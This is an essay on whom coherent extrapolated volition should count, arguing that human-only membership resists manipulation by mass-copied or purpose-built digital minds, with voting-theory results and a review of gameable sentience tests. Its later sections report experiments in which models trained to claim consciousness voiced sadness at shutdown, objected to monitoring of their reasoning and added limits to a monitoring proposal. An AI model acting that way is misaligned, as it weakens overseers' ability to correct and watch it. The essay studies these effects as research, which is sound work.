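# Human-only membership as a defense against copied and purpose-built minds

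## Who is counted when an AI serves extrapolated human wishes

Under some proposals, a very capable AI would work out what a population would want if its members were better informed and had thought longer, and would act on that rather than on a fixed list of values. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whose wishes to include. Living adults are the obvious candidates, but one can also make a case for infants, the dead, future generations, animals and minds that run on computers. Unlike the other candidates, computer-based minds could be manufactured in large numbers, and perhaps to order.

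Builders cannot leave the AI to decide who is counted. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) divides the design of such a system into three choices: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how the system identifies them) and aggregation (how it combines them into one). Designers have to make all three at the outset, because a process can reconsider its membership only by consulting the members it already has. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

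A mistake at the outset could also be permanent. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warns that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, may be unstoppable after its designers specify its original motivations. He was writing about motivations in general, but a rule about whose wishes the machine serves is surely one of them.

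### From one person's wishes to everyone's

A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. For example, someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds none and brings lemonade instead, guessing that the person would have asked for it after looking inside. The example comes from *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote for Arbital, a now-defunct online encyclopedia.

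In the lemonade case, one extra fact is enough to change the wish. Argument can also change a wish. A person bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a society over time. Self-knowledge can have the same effect. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believes the motive is kindness, and would drop the idea after seeing how much of that motive was bitterness toward people who wear them.

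*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to the whole species. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI do what the extrapolated volitions of existing humans agree on, meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Where the extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI mostly does not intervene. For example, it would prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would refuse that on reflection, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them.

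On the 2004 account, a shared wish gains force as more people hold it and as they hold it more strongly, so agreement is not a simple majority vote. A mild, confused preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Blocking an outcome also takes less agreement than bringing one about. Yudkowsky came to regard these rules as guesses about a good long-term arrangement, which need not be built into the AI from the start. He calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want next.

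The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings who are counted, meaning that the AI extrapolates and combines their volitions. Each member has a *weight*, which is its share of influence over the combined result. Yudkowsky starts from equal weights, and wrote in 2004 that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. With equal weights, each new member slightly reduces every other member's share.

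### Why Yudkowsky starts from existing humans

The 2004 paper starts from "humanity's billions as they exist today" and lets the majority of extrapolated volitions decide later whether to extend citizenship, for instance to chimpanzees. The Arbital article, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023, gives fuller reasons for this starting point by going through the groups that someone might want to add.

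If designers wrongly include mammals in the extrapolation base, the error is locked in. Leaving mammals out is less risky, on this view, because the extrapolation can correct the omission. If nearly all humans would conclude after long thought that mammals deserve a say, their extrapolated volitions will give mammals one. Yudkowsky had already used this kind of reasoning in 2004 to explain why an AI should start from a collective decision instead of granting each individual their own wish. He argued that a collective can later choose to free its members from one another, but separate individuals cannot go back and redesign the rules between them.

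Extrapolated animals might also have preferences that humans would bitterly regret empowering. Yudkowsky imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's. People can care a great deal about a creature's welfare without wanting to carry out its considered plans for the world.

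A group that is left out can still be protected, because members can extend protection or membership to it later. If most people's extrapolated volitions favored including Leo Szilard, the physicist who died in 1964, as a matter of fairness, the AI could extrapolate him too. People who love animals can use part of their own influence to protect them. Since most people would gain little from hurting animals, even a small group that strongly objects should usually prevail. Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable that animal lovers have to use their influence this way, given that others do not share their view.

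How reassuring this is depends on the members. An excluded group has no say in whether it is admitted, so it stays excluded for as long as the members want. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper allows that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. It calls this "a real possibility" but advises against changing the procedure to prevent it. The Arbital article does sketch a check, though one that still leaves excluded beings dependent on a human veto. The extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project could reject the result. The AI would then try again, leaving out any volitions that would show no concern for others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' volitions rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely.

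The remaining reason is political. "The people who are still alive" is a simple boundary on which rivals might settle without a fight. This makes it a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out, even when they cannot reach it by bargaining. Yudkowsky needs this reason because the worries about fixed errors and alien preferences, on their own, could also justify the AI's builders in extrapolating only their own wishes and adding the rest of humanity later if that turned out to be right. The builders can't easily do this because the rest of humanity is here and can object and withdraw its support, which other mammals cannot do. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot either, but Yudkowsky includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes and partly because exceptions would make the boundary less simple.

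A reader's comment on Arbital disputes that the line is so natural. One person might propose equal weight for everyone alive, another might propose weight in proportion to present influence, and others might include all creatures that an AI could extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, or future generations. The commenter finds none of these proposals compelling enough to end the argument, and adds that equal weight looks like an odd way to avoid conflict, since it takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project. This objection is fair, but it applies more to equal weights than to the choice of members, because weighting by present influence would still include only living people.

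The political reason for counting only humans has another weakness, which matters more for digital minds. That reason excludes other mammals because they do not sponsor the project, permit it or get angry about it, but a computer-based mind with human abilities could do all three. If many such minds took part in politics before anyone ran a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), "everyone in the current political process" would no longer describe only humans, and limiting membership to humans would need a different justification.

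None of Yudkowsky's reasons involves copying. The Arbital article considers mammals, the dead and intelligent life elsewhere, and nobody creates more of these to sway an AI. Baum makes a separate argument about copying, based on an observation he credits to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People can readily copy AIs in large numbers, so AIs with standing could easily drown out the human population. Baum does not treat this as decisive, because whether the AIs would control the outcome depends on how the system measures and aggregates views. The two arguments are independent, so an AI lab could reject everything Yudkowsky says about mammals and still worry about copying.

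### Digital minds, and what it means to leave them out

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether someone designed it from scratch or copied it from a brain. An *upload* is a digital mind made by scanning and emulating a particular human brain. A *digital person* is a digital mind that has whatever makes a human a person with moral claims of their own. An accurate upload would be a strong candidate for digital personhood. A digital mind with no human original might also qualify, and some digital minds might fall well short.

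Other writers define the terms differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, also includes brain simulations but asked its participants to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The survey's designers considered telling participants how to decide where one digital mind ends and another begins, but chose not to. That may do little harm in a forecast, but a system that gives each member equal weight needs a rule for whether a thousand running copies of one program count as a thousand members or one.

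Digital minds also need not resemble human ones. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe biological minds as a small part of a much larger space of possible minds, and warn that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for other minds. They are particularly concerned with digital minds that have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence.

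A human-only rule need not imply that digital minds do not matter, though it can sound that way. People often confuse three things, but a being can have one without another. A being has *moral status* if what happens to it matters for its own sake. It has *protection* if something restrains others from harming it. It is *counted* if its extrapolated volition goes into the base. In most countries a dog has some legal protection from cruelty but no vote. Szilard was a person by anyone's standard, but Yudkowsky's CEV leaves him out. A careless membership rule could even count a program that has no moral status.

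Arguments for giving AIs legal standing are easily extended to membership in the extrapolation base, but they may not justify it. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard's argument that AIs with the right attributes, including self-consciousness, should have legal standing, and adds that the bar for standing in a process like CEV should if anything be lower, since it takes no courtroom skills. But a party to a lawsuit gets a hearing about a particular wrong, whereas a member of the extrapolation base gets a share of control over everybody's future. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, leave room for this distinction when they write that some digital minds might have grounds for claiming "degrees of moral and/or political status", and that current human norms will not always suit them.

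Minds excluded from membership could still be protected in two ways. The first is *representation through concern*, in which members care about the minds left out. Moret explains in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the standard CEV extrapolates only presently existing humans, so the interests of animals and possible future digital minds affect the AI's goals only as far as humans, on reflection, care about them. Moret thinks this serves those it leaves out poorly. The second is a limit that designers write in directly and that no volition can override. *Position* (2026), a paper on what to align AI with, defends such limits for honesty and lawfulness, so that an AI would not deceive people even if idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception. Designers could in principle write in a ban on cruelty to digital minds the same way. Yudkowsky,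 however, refused to build any bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he thought that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

No one runs an AI that computes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, considers it too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI. The question of whom CEV should count still matters in 2026 because the leading AI companies aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can, as MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes, and researchers still use CEV as a reference point when they argue over what such an AI should serve.

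The argument for human-only membership is that a base limited to biological humans is harder to manipulate by copying or designing minds than one open to every being that passes a sentience test.

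## How copying minds buys influence

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai published a very short story about a man who captures coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) without building his own AI. The story is set in 2045. The villain, Dr. Evil, is racing the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to create the first machine intelligence, and he is losing. The institute's AI is in final testing and will start extrapolating humanity's volition in a week. Dr. Evil can scan and emulate brains, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up.

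Dr. Evil decides that he does not need to catch up. CEV gives every human equal weight, and he assumes that an upload counts as human, which is open to dispute. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, the rest of humanity will hold less than 1 percent of the weight. He has room for only a few hundred uploads, but with compression, a trillion identical files take up little more space than one. Since the AI might treat identical copies as a single individual, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so all trillion just fit.

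If "a few hundred" means 300, each copy's own experience can take up about one three-billionth of the space that a full mind needs. To give a trillion copies an experience each within a week, Dr. Evil would have to produce about 1.65 million experiences a second, which would be difficult with slow emulations. The story omits this problem, but he could avoid it by writing a small false memory into each file instead of running the copies.

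He also has to know the membership rule in advance. A project could keep the rule secret, but the public would have good reason to distrust it for not saying whose wishes a superintelligence would serve.

### The price of a share

Suppose the extrapolation base has *N* members with equal weight, and an attacker adds *n* minds that all want the same thing. The attacker's share is

*s* = *n* / (*N* + *n*)

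and solving for *n* gives the number of minds needed for a chosen share:

*n* = *sN* / (1 − *s*)

With about 8 billion existing members, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of the weight | Minds needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81 million |
| 10% | 889 million |
| 50% | 8 billion |
| 90% | 72 billion |
| 99% | 792 billion |

Dr. Evil's trillion copies would hold 99.2 percent of the weight, and each living person's weight would fall to 1/126 of what it was.

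Each additional percentage point of the weight takes more copies than the last. Going from half the weight to 99 percent takes another 784 billion minds. That would deter an attacker who had to buy a computer for every copy, but it would hardly deter one who needed only a little disk space for each. An attacker could also raise the share by killing members to reduce *N*, but that is harder to hide than storing copies.

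The smaller shares in the table may matter more than the larger ones, because CEV requires less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. Someone who only wants to block something therefore needs far fewer copies than someone with a detailed plan for the world. Yudkowsky set no numerical thresholds, so nobody can say exactly what a given share could block or bring about.

Anyone who expects a rival to copy minds has a reason to do it too. If two rivals each add a trillion minds, each holds 49.8 percent of the total and the rest of humanity holds 0.4 percent, so people who make no copies lose influence whichever side wins.

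### Four kinds of copy

A defense that works against one kind of copy may fail against another. Exact copies are the easiest to catch, since a program can compare two files and find them identical. Deciding whether to count them as one member is harder. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. But the second run doesn't add a new opinion. It wants the same things for the same reasons, so extrapolating its wishes gives the AI no new information. A designer could care twice as much about pain in two identical runs as in one and still give the pair a single member's weight.

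Once copies have different memories, checking for identical files no longer detects them, and the designer needs a threshold for how different two minds must be to count as two. If the threshold is low, the copies in Dr. Evil's archive count as separate minds. A high threshold could count two uploads of the same woman as one mind, even if they had spent thirty years apart in different jobs and marriages and anyone who met them would regard them as separate people.

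In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of how democracy might work among uploads, one participant suggested withholding the vote from new copies until they had diverged from the original. Another compared this to the 18 years that children wait to vote. A waiting period would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterward. Someone replied that designers could make uploads that do not diverge, and that competition would favor them.

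Purpose-built minds need not resemble their maker or one another. Someone could design a million personalities with different memories, tastes and native languages who share one political conviction. Any measure of overall similarity would classify them as separate people, and in most respects they would be. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineering and inspecting AIs' motivations will eventually give employers and governments agents who are highly aligned with them.

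Unlike an ordinary ballot-stuffer, the maker of such minds needs their convictions to survive the extrapolation, which would remove any that rest on a factual mistake. Dr. Evil has the same problem, since he may turn out on reflection not to want what he wants now. A designer who can test many candidate minds and keep only those whose views hold up under argument has a better chance of success than Dr. Evil.

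Designers might also gain influence by making minds with stronger preferences. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that in standard utility theory, the strength of a preference has meaning only in relation to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so saying that one mind wants something a thousand times more than another means nothing until someone picks a common scale. Some scales give every agent an equal say, which mostly prevents anyone from gaining influence through intensity but doesn't prevent them from gaining it by making more minds. In Yudkowsky's version, stronger wishes carry more force, so a maker could gain influence through both intensity and numbers.

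Some people might copy themselves with no intent to manipulate the AI. One reader of Dai's story imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV, splits into a trillion branches to examine a trillion hypotheses, and merges them again when one branch finds the answer. If the AI fixes its membership before the branches merge, the scientist gets the same 99.2 percent share as Dr. Evil.

Ordinary business could have a similar effect without any one person being responsible. Shulman and Bostrom expect that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially as long as their work pays for the hardware, and that firms would feel pressure to erase obsolete minds and immediately replace them with the newest edition. The extrapolation base would then consist mostly of whichever minds were profitable at the time. Bostrom and Shulman add that where employers want compliance, an unusually compliant individual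 could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A rule against fraud would not affect these cases, since nobody in them is trying to influence CEV.

### Changing the vote or controlling the copying

Once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, Bostrom and Shulman write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation." They argue in an earlier paper that without either change, existing democratic principles would entitle a large digital majority to political control, including control over property rights and welfare payments.

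Shulman and Bostrom reason that restrictions on digital minds may be acceptable if people would accept similar ones for humans with the same abilities. For example, if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, to keep the welfare system from soon going bankrupt. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would probably amend their constitutions to stop the rich from buying elections with "voting-clones", for instance by making the creator share a vote with the copies.

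For CEV, regulating the creation of minds looks like a weaker option than changing the vote. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Dr. Evil's archive sits on a private disk and is about a week old. Inspectors would have to find every such archive before the AI fixed its membership, and if they missed one, there might be no later election to correct the result. Changing the vote requires no such search, because the AI's builders write the rule themselves. A human-only rule is one such change, which keeps weights equal but narrows the group that receives them.

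### Would the copies agree?

Some readers of Dai's story doubted that the plan would work even if the AI counted every copy. They argued that each copy of a man who wants to rule the world would want to rule it himself. The trillion copies would therefore be rivals, and the wishes that ordinary people share would prevail over their separate ones.

Whether copies of Dr. Evil would share a goal depends on what he wants. A goal is *indexical* if it refers to whoever holds it, as "I should rule the world" does. A trillion copies of a man with that goal would have a trillion incompatible goals. But "a Dr. Evil should rule the world" means the same thing whichever copy holds it, and so does "everyone should live under my church's law". Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals are not indexical produces a population of agents with the same motivations. Most of the causes that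 people organize around are not indexical either, and someone who builds minds to order can simply choose a goal that all the copies will share.

Even selfish copies might all prefer a lottery to decide which of them rules, or an equal division of the world among themselves, to a plan that leaves most of the world to biological humans. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include how people would influence one another as they grew up together, so the copies might well agree on such a bargain. Even if they did not, copies with 99 percent of the weight could block anything the other 1 percent wanted that conflicted with the copies' ambitions. The AI would then do very little for humanity, which is better than an AI that serves Dr. Evil but still a failure.

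### Would the copies deserve their weight?

Another reader accepted that the plan would work but saw nothing wrong with the result. This reader argued that if most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, then it really is important to give the copies what they want.

This objection assumes that moral status settles how much political power a mind should have, but Bostrom and Shulman separate the two. They suggest that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. But they allow that copies made through illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, partly to reduce the incentive to make them.

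The incentive seems to me the better answer to the objection, and it doesn't depend on anyone's merits. If influence goes to whoever makes the most minds, people will make minds to gain influence.

 

Those minds would be made to serve someone else's plan, and their makers might have no means or intention of looking after them. Dr. Evil's copies, for example, lie in storage, where nothing happens to them. If anyone owes them anything, it is presumably the chance to run and live decently, which an AI could give them without giving them control of the world.

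The answer addresses only part of the objection. Bostrom and Shulman write about *illegal* mass replication, which would not include the scientist's branches or an upload whose employer lawfully copied her decades ago. A limit on these copies' weight would disadvantage them, though they have broken no rule, in order to remove a temptation from other people.

A related objection is that families and nations have always gained influence by having more children, and copying only does this faster. Participants in *Ideas wanted* noted that children already tend to share their parents' politics and religion. The difference is one of degree, but it is very large. A couple with ten children adds ten people to a population of 8 billion, waits about two decades for them to grow up, and cannot count on all ten agreeing with their parents.

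### One machine with many names

Computer scientists call forging multiple identities to gain influence a *Sybil attack*. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store one another's files or divide up calculations. Giving the same job to several computers protects such a network against a dishonest participant, but the protection fails if those computers are really one machine using several names.

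A network might try to stop this by making each newcomer do work that would tie up a small computer, such as solving a puzzle. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. Unless the network tests everyone at the same moment, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same hardware to take the test under one name after another. Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If five participants must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with five accepted names can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that large networks can reliably prevent the attack only with a trusted central authority that vouches for one identity per participant.

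Much of this applies to the extrapolation base. If hardware limits how many minds someone can make, giving each mind equal weight comes close to weighting people by how much hardware they have. Vouching resembles letting existing members extend membership to others later. If enough copies get in at the start, their extrapolated volitions can favor admitting the rest.

Copying is in one respect harder to counter than a Sybil attack. Douceur's attacker is a single machine pretending to be many, so an honest authority can expose it. Dr. Evil's diverged copies may really be many minds, in which case an authority that issued one certificate per mind would give them a trillion.

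### Why a vote cannot simply ignore duplicates

If a voting rule made extra names useless, nobody would need to check identities. Yokoo and colleagues first studied this possibility for online auctions. Conitzer and Yokoo review the results for auctions and elections in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010). They call a procedure *false-name-proof* if no one ever benefits from taking part under more than one name. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because one person who prefers option A can outvote two who prefer option B by voting under three names.

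With two options, the following rule does pass. If all the votes are for the same option, that option wins. Otherwise a fair coin decides. Consider a supporter of A who is thinking of voting twice:

- If nobody else votes for B, a single vote is enough for A to win.
- If A and B both have other supporters, the coin decides whatever this voter does.
- If the others all vote for B, one vote for A forces a coin flip, and a second vote adds nothing.

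The rule has an obvious drawback. With 100 supporters of A and one supporter of B, each option still has a 50 percent chance.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) proved that no better rule exists under two further conditions. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats the options alike, and *participation* means that nobody ever does better by not voting. A short argument shows why this holds for two options. If each side already has at least one vote, another vote for A must not raise A's chances, because a supporter of A could then gain by casting it under a false name. It must not lower them either, because a supporter of A could then gain by not voting. The extra vote therefore changes nothing, and the same is true of extra votes for B. This means A has the same chance of winning at 100 to 1 as at 1 to 1, and neutrality makes that chance one half.

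Adding more options makes the results worse. The best rule that Conitzer found draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. If there are ten options and every voter has the same favorite, that favorite still loses 80 percent of the time, because it appears in the drawn pair only one time in five.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that the problem also gets worse as the electorate grows, because the chance that everyone agrees shrinks toward zero. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 99 percent chance of preferring A, they will all prefer A in only about one in 23,000 elections. A coin flip will decide nearly all the others.

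Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, examined a weaker requirement that guards only against someone casting the same vote repeatedly, such as a person who keeps refreshing a web page and clicking the same option. They proved that, together with participation, this requirement still means that a repeated vote can never change the outcome. They also proved that a voting rule that doesn't use chance cannot meet both requirements and treat all options alike when voters may rank the options in any order.

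### What would have to change

These theorems concern ballots, whereas in CEV the AI works out what its members want, so nobody can cast a false vote. But if each copy becomes a member, someone deciding whether to make another copy is in much the same position as a voter deciding whether to open another account. If the combined result depends on how many members hold a view, making more members who hold it can shift the result toward that view.

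One remedy is to make extra votes expensive. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for choosing between two options when voters can cast one vote for free but must pay for each additional vote. When both options have support, the leading option's chance of winning is 50 percent plus the product of its lead and the cost of an extra vote, capped at 100 percent. The cost is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. At a cost of 0.15, a one-vote lead gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and a four-vote lead guarantees victory. As the electorate grows, this rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

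This solution works poorly against copied minds, because control over CEV is worth so much and a copy may cost so little. Suppose a copy costs a trillionth of what that control is worth to the attacker. If 8 billion people then favored one option and one person favored the other, the 8 billion would win with a probability of 50.8 percent. The rule also assumes that each cheater pays alone. Wagman and Conitzer found that when supporters can share the cost, even the best rule can go against the majority at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates, if the cost is 0.1 and opinion is split no more unevenly than two to one.

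Another option is to give up neutrality, and CEV already leans toward leaving things alone. If the AI acted only when every member agreed, copying would be pointless, since copies can't consent for anyone else and a single objector can already block everything. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a related result by Fioravanti and Massó for voters who choose a set of items and judge each item separately. The only rules that resist both duplicate and insincere votes, and allow any set to be chosen, are those in which each item needs either one vote or all of them. Extra copies of a vote add no power under these rules, but one fanatic among 8 billion people could block any action if unanimity were required, or force it through if one vote were enough.

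The remaining approach is to check identities. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (2007) studies how to do this with as little effort as possible, by testing whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discarding some if they did not. Conitzer and Yokoo list other methods, including government identity numbers and the puzzles websites use to tell humans from computers. All of these methods rely on one person being behind the false names. A digital mind with human abilities would pass the website puzzle. A test for whether two votes came from different people gives no clear answer when the voters are two copies whose memories diverged a week ago.

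Builders who want CEV to respond to how many people hold a view therefore have to control either which minds become members or how much weight an additional mind adds, because the voting rule alone cannot solve the problem.

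## How sentience tests fare against copied and purpose-built minds

A sentience test would admit a being to the extrapolation base on evidence that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think this capacity gives a being moral standing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value*. If they are right, a sentience test checks for the basis of moral standing itself, instead of using species as a proxy for it.

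An accurate sentience test also gives the same verdict on an upload and the woman it was copied from if the two think and feel exactly alike. Bostrom and Shulman apply their principle of equal moral status to minds that differ only in whether they run on neurons or chips. They see its main purpose as keeping digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, though they accept that it may need limits to be politically feasible.

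Researchers can also revise a test as they learn more. In 2021, for example, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for a British government department. Such evidence can't change who qualifies under a rule that names a species. But revision helps most before the AI fixes its membership, because mistaken admissions are hard to undo afterward.

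Philosophers disagree about what a sentience test should look for. Some think consciousness is enough for moral standing, even without pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Others base moral standing on desires or agency, which may not require consciousness. The Global Priorities Institute notes that if a minimal kind of desire is enough, some existing AI systems may already qualify. The choice between these views could therefore change the number of digital minds with moral standing by billions.

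### What an examiner could look at

The simplest approach is to observe what a system does and says about itself. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, gives everyday examples: ChatGPT says it is "happy to help", Claude apologizes for its mistakes, and AI models push back when users try to manipulate them. More careful tests look for choices in which the system gives something up. In a 2024 experiment by Keeling and colleagues, several language models (AIs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) gave up some progress on a task to avoid a stated amount of pain, and the trade-off depended on how intense the pain was said to be. Scientists treat similar trade-offs in animals as a sign of feeling. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) proposes comparing what a model says it prefers with what it chooses.

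Another approach looks inside the system. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and an updated account in 2025, Butlin, Long and colleagues draw indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and check whether an AI has them. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely among its specialized parts. Higher-order theories require the system to represent its own mental states, and recurrent processing theory requires feedback loops. A system with more of these indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness. DeTure (2026) reports in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* that the survey found no AI that met all the criteria of any one theory, though several systems met some criteria from more than one.

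An advantage of an indicator list is that a system gets no credit for talking fluently about feelings. But the theories behind the list were made for humans and are vague about other minds. The Global Priorities Institute points out that global workspace theory leaves open how many parts must receive a broadcast, which hardly matters for people but could decide whether a simple program counts as conscious. It adds that few well-developed theories explain why experiences feel good or bad, so a list of consciousness indicators may not detect sentience.

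*The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses another gap, between access and phenomenal consciousness. *Access consciousness* is the ability to use and report one's own thoughts, such as being able to say that one is thinking of a white bear. *Phenomenal consciousness* means that the thought also feels like something. Some of the theories mainly explain access, and researchers disagree about whether access always comes with feeling.

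An examiner could instead study how the system is physically built. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form an irreducible whole, and some philosophers think only a narrow range of materials, such as living neurons, can support consciousness. If they are right, no digital mind should pass, and the test would exclude uploads just as a human-only rule does. Bostrom and Shulman reject both views. They think an accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and object that integrated information theory allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities. Builders who adopt a physical test would have to take a side in this dispute, and their choice would largely determine which digital minds can join.

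### Passing without feeling anything

In *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews describe what they call the *gaming problem*. An animal that tends its wound gives some evidence of pain, because it has not learned the behavior from people's descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from human writing, including descriptions of what pain is like and how people in pain behave, so it can produce the signs that persuade us something is in pain, whether or not it feels anything.

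The gaming problem arises even if nobody is trying to cheat. A maker who wants more weight in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can make it much worse by training a system specifically to pass the tests. Indicator lists are harder to game because a system can't satisfy them through talk alone, but a manipulator can use a published list to decide which parts to build. The Global Priorities Institute raises the possibility of building digital minds that satisfy several theories' conditions at once, so that people can be more confident the minds are conscious. A manipulator could use the same method to get past examiners who disagree about which theory is true.

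A mind built to pass a sentience test might be a very small program. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. They suspect that either the theories or the literal readings are wrong, and that significant consciousness takes significant computation. But an examiner who relied on a literal reading would still admit the simple programs, and a manipulator could copy them with fewer resources than a human-level mind would require.

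### Training a model to say it is conscious

Experiments published since 2025 show that training and prompting easily change what AI models say about their consciousness. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. They used 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

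The model now sometimes said it was sad about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it deserved moral consideration. When the researchers invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. These shifts were broader than those in control models, such as one trained to claim it was a toaster. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less strongly.

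This matters for any test that looks for a consistent pattern instead of a single claim. In this experiment, objections to being switched off came with the claim to be conscious, so a maker would not have to train each objection separately. An examiner therefore could not assume that a faker would remember to make the claim but forget to object. Instructing an unmodified GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally had an even stronger effect than the training. However, the study mostly measured what the models said, and they kept helping with tasks that they said conflicted with their preferences. A test that required them to give something up for those preferences might therefore have been harder to pass.

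Changing what a model claims about itself does not take a large company's resources. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models on consumer graphics cards. They used 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", with 90 for training and 10 for evaluation. Each model wrote several answers, an unmodified copy of it scored them for human-like expression, and training favored the answers with higher scores. The researchers then repeated the process with the reward reversed, so that training favored lower scores.

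The two versions of Qwen3-4B started out the same but gave opposite answers when asked about the end of their existence. One replied that it felt anxious. The other replied that it had no consciousness or sense of self that could make it anxious. The differences between them on standard tests of reasoning, truthfulness and other abilities were mostly small. A maker could therefore change a system's statements about its feelings without making it much less useful.

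Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements to their source in the training data. Companies first train a language model on a vast collection of text, then on a much smaller set of selected conversations and on preferences between answers. The phrase "as an AI language model" did not occur in one of the large collections Šekrst searched, and occurred about 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in another. In the selected conversations for a model called OLMo 2, it occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion.

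The finished model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 trials. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. The same prompt had produced only 3 claims of consciousness after an earlier stage of training. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of an inner state only if that state helps cause the statement. A statement caused by training examples instead is evidence about those examples. The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by commercial standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models.

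### Would looking inside expose a fake?

An examiner could try to find out whether a model is lying by studying the numerical activity inside it. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, altered this activity in three small models. When they removed a pattern associated with refusing harmful requests, the models' ratings of their own consciousness rose from 2.31 to 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings rose to 7.17 when they instead added a pattern that separates claims of consciousness from denials.

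The second change also raised how much mind the models attributed to technology in general, from 1.88 to 6.82, and strengthened their stated belief in God. These wider effects count against taking the result as a sign that safety training hides an honest belief, because better access to its own feelings would not obviously change a model's stated belief in God. Šekrst adds that the researchers built the pattern from the difference between affirming and denying answers. Its success shows that they found what controls the answer, which may have no connection to any feeling.

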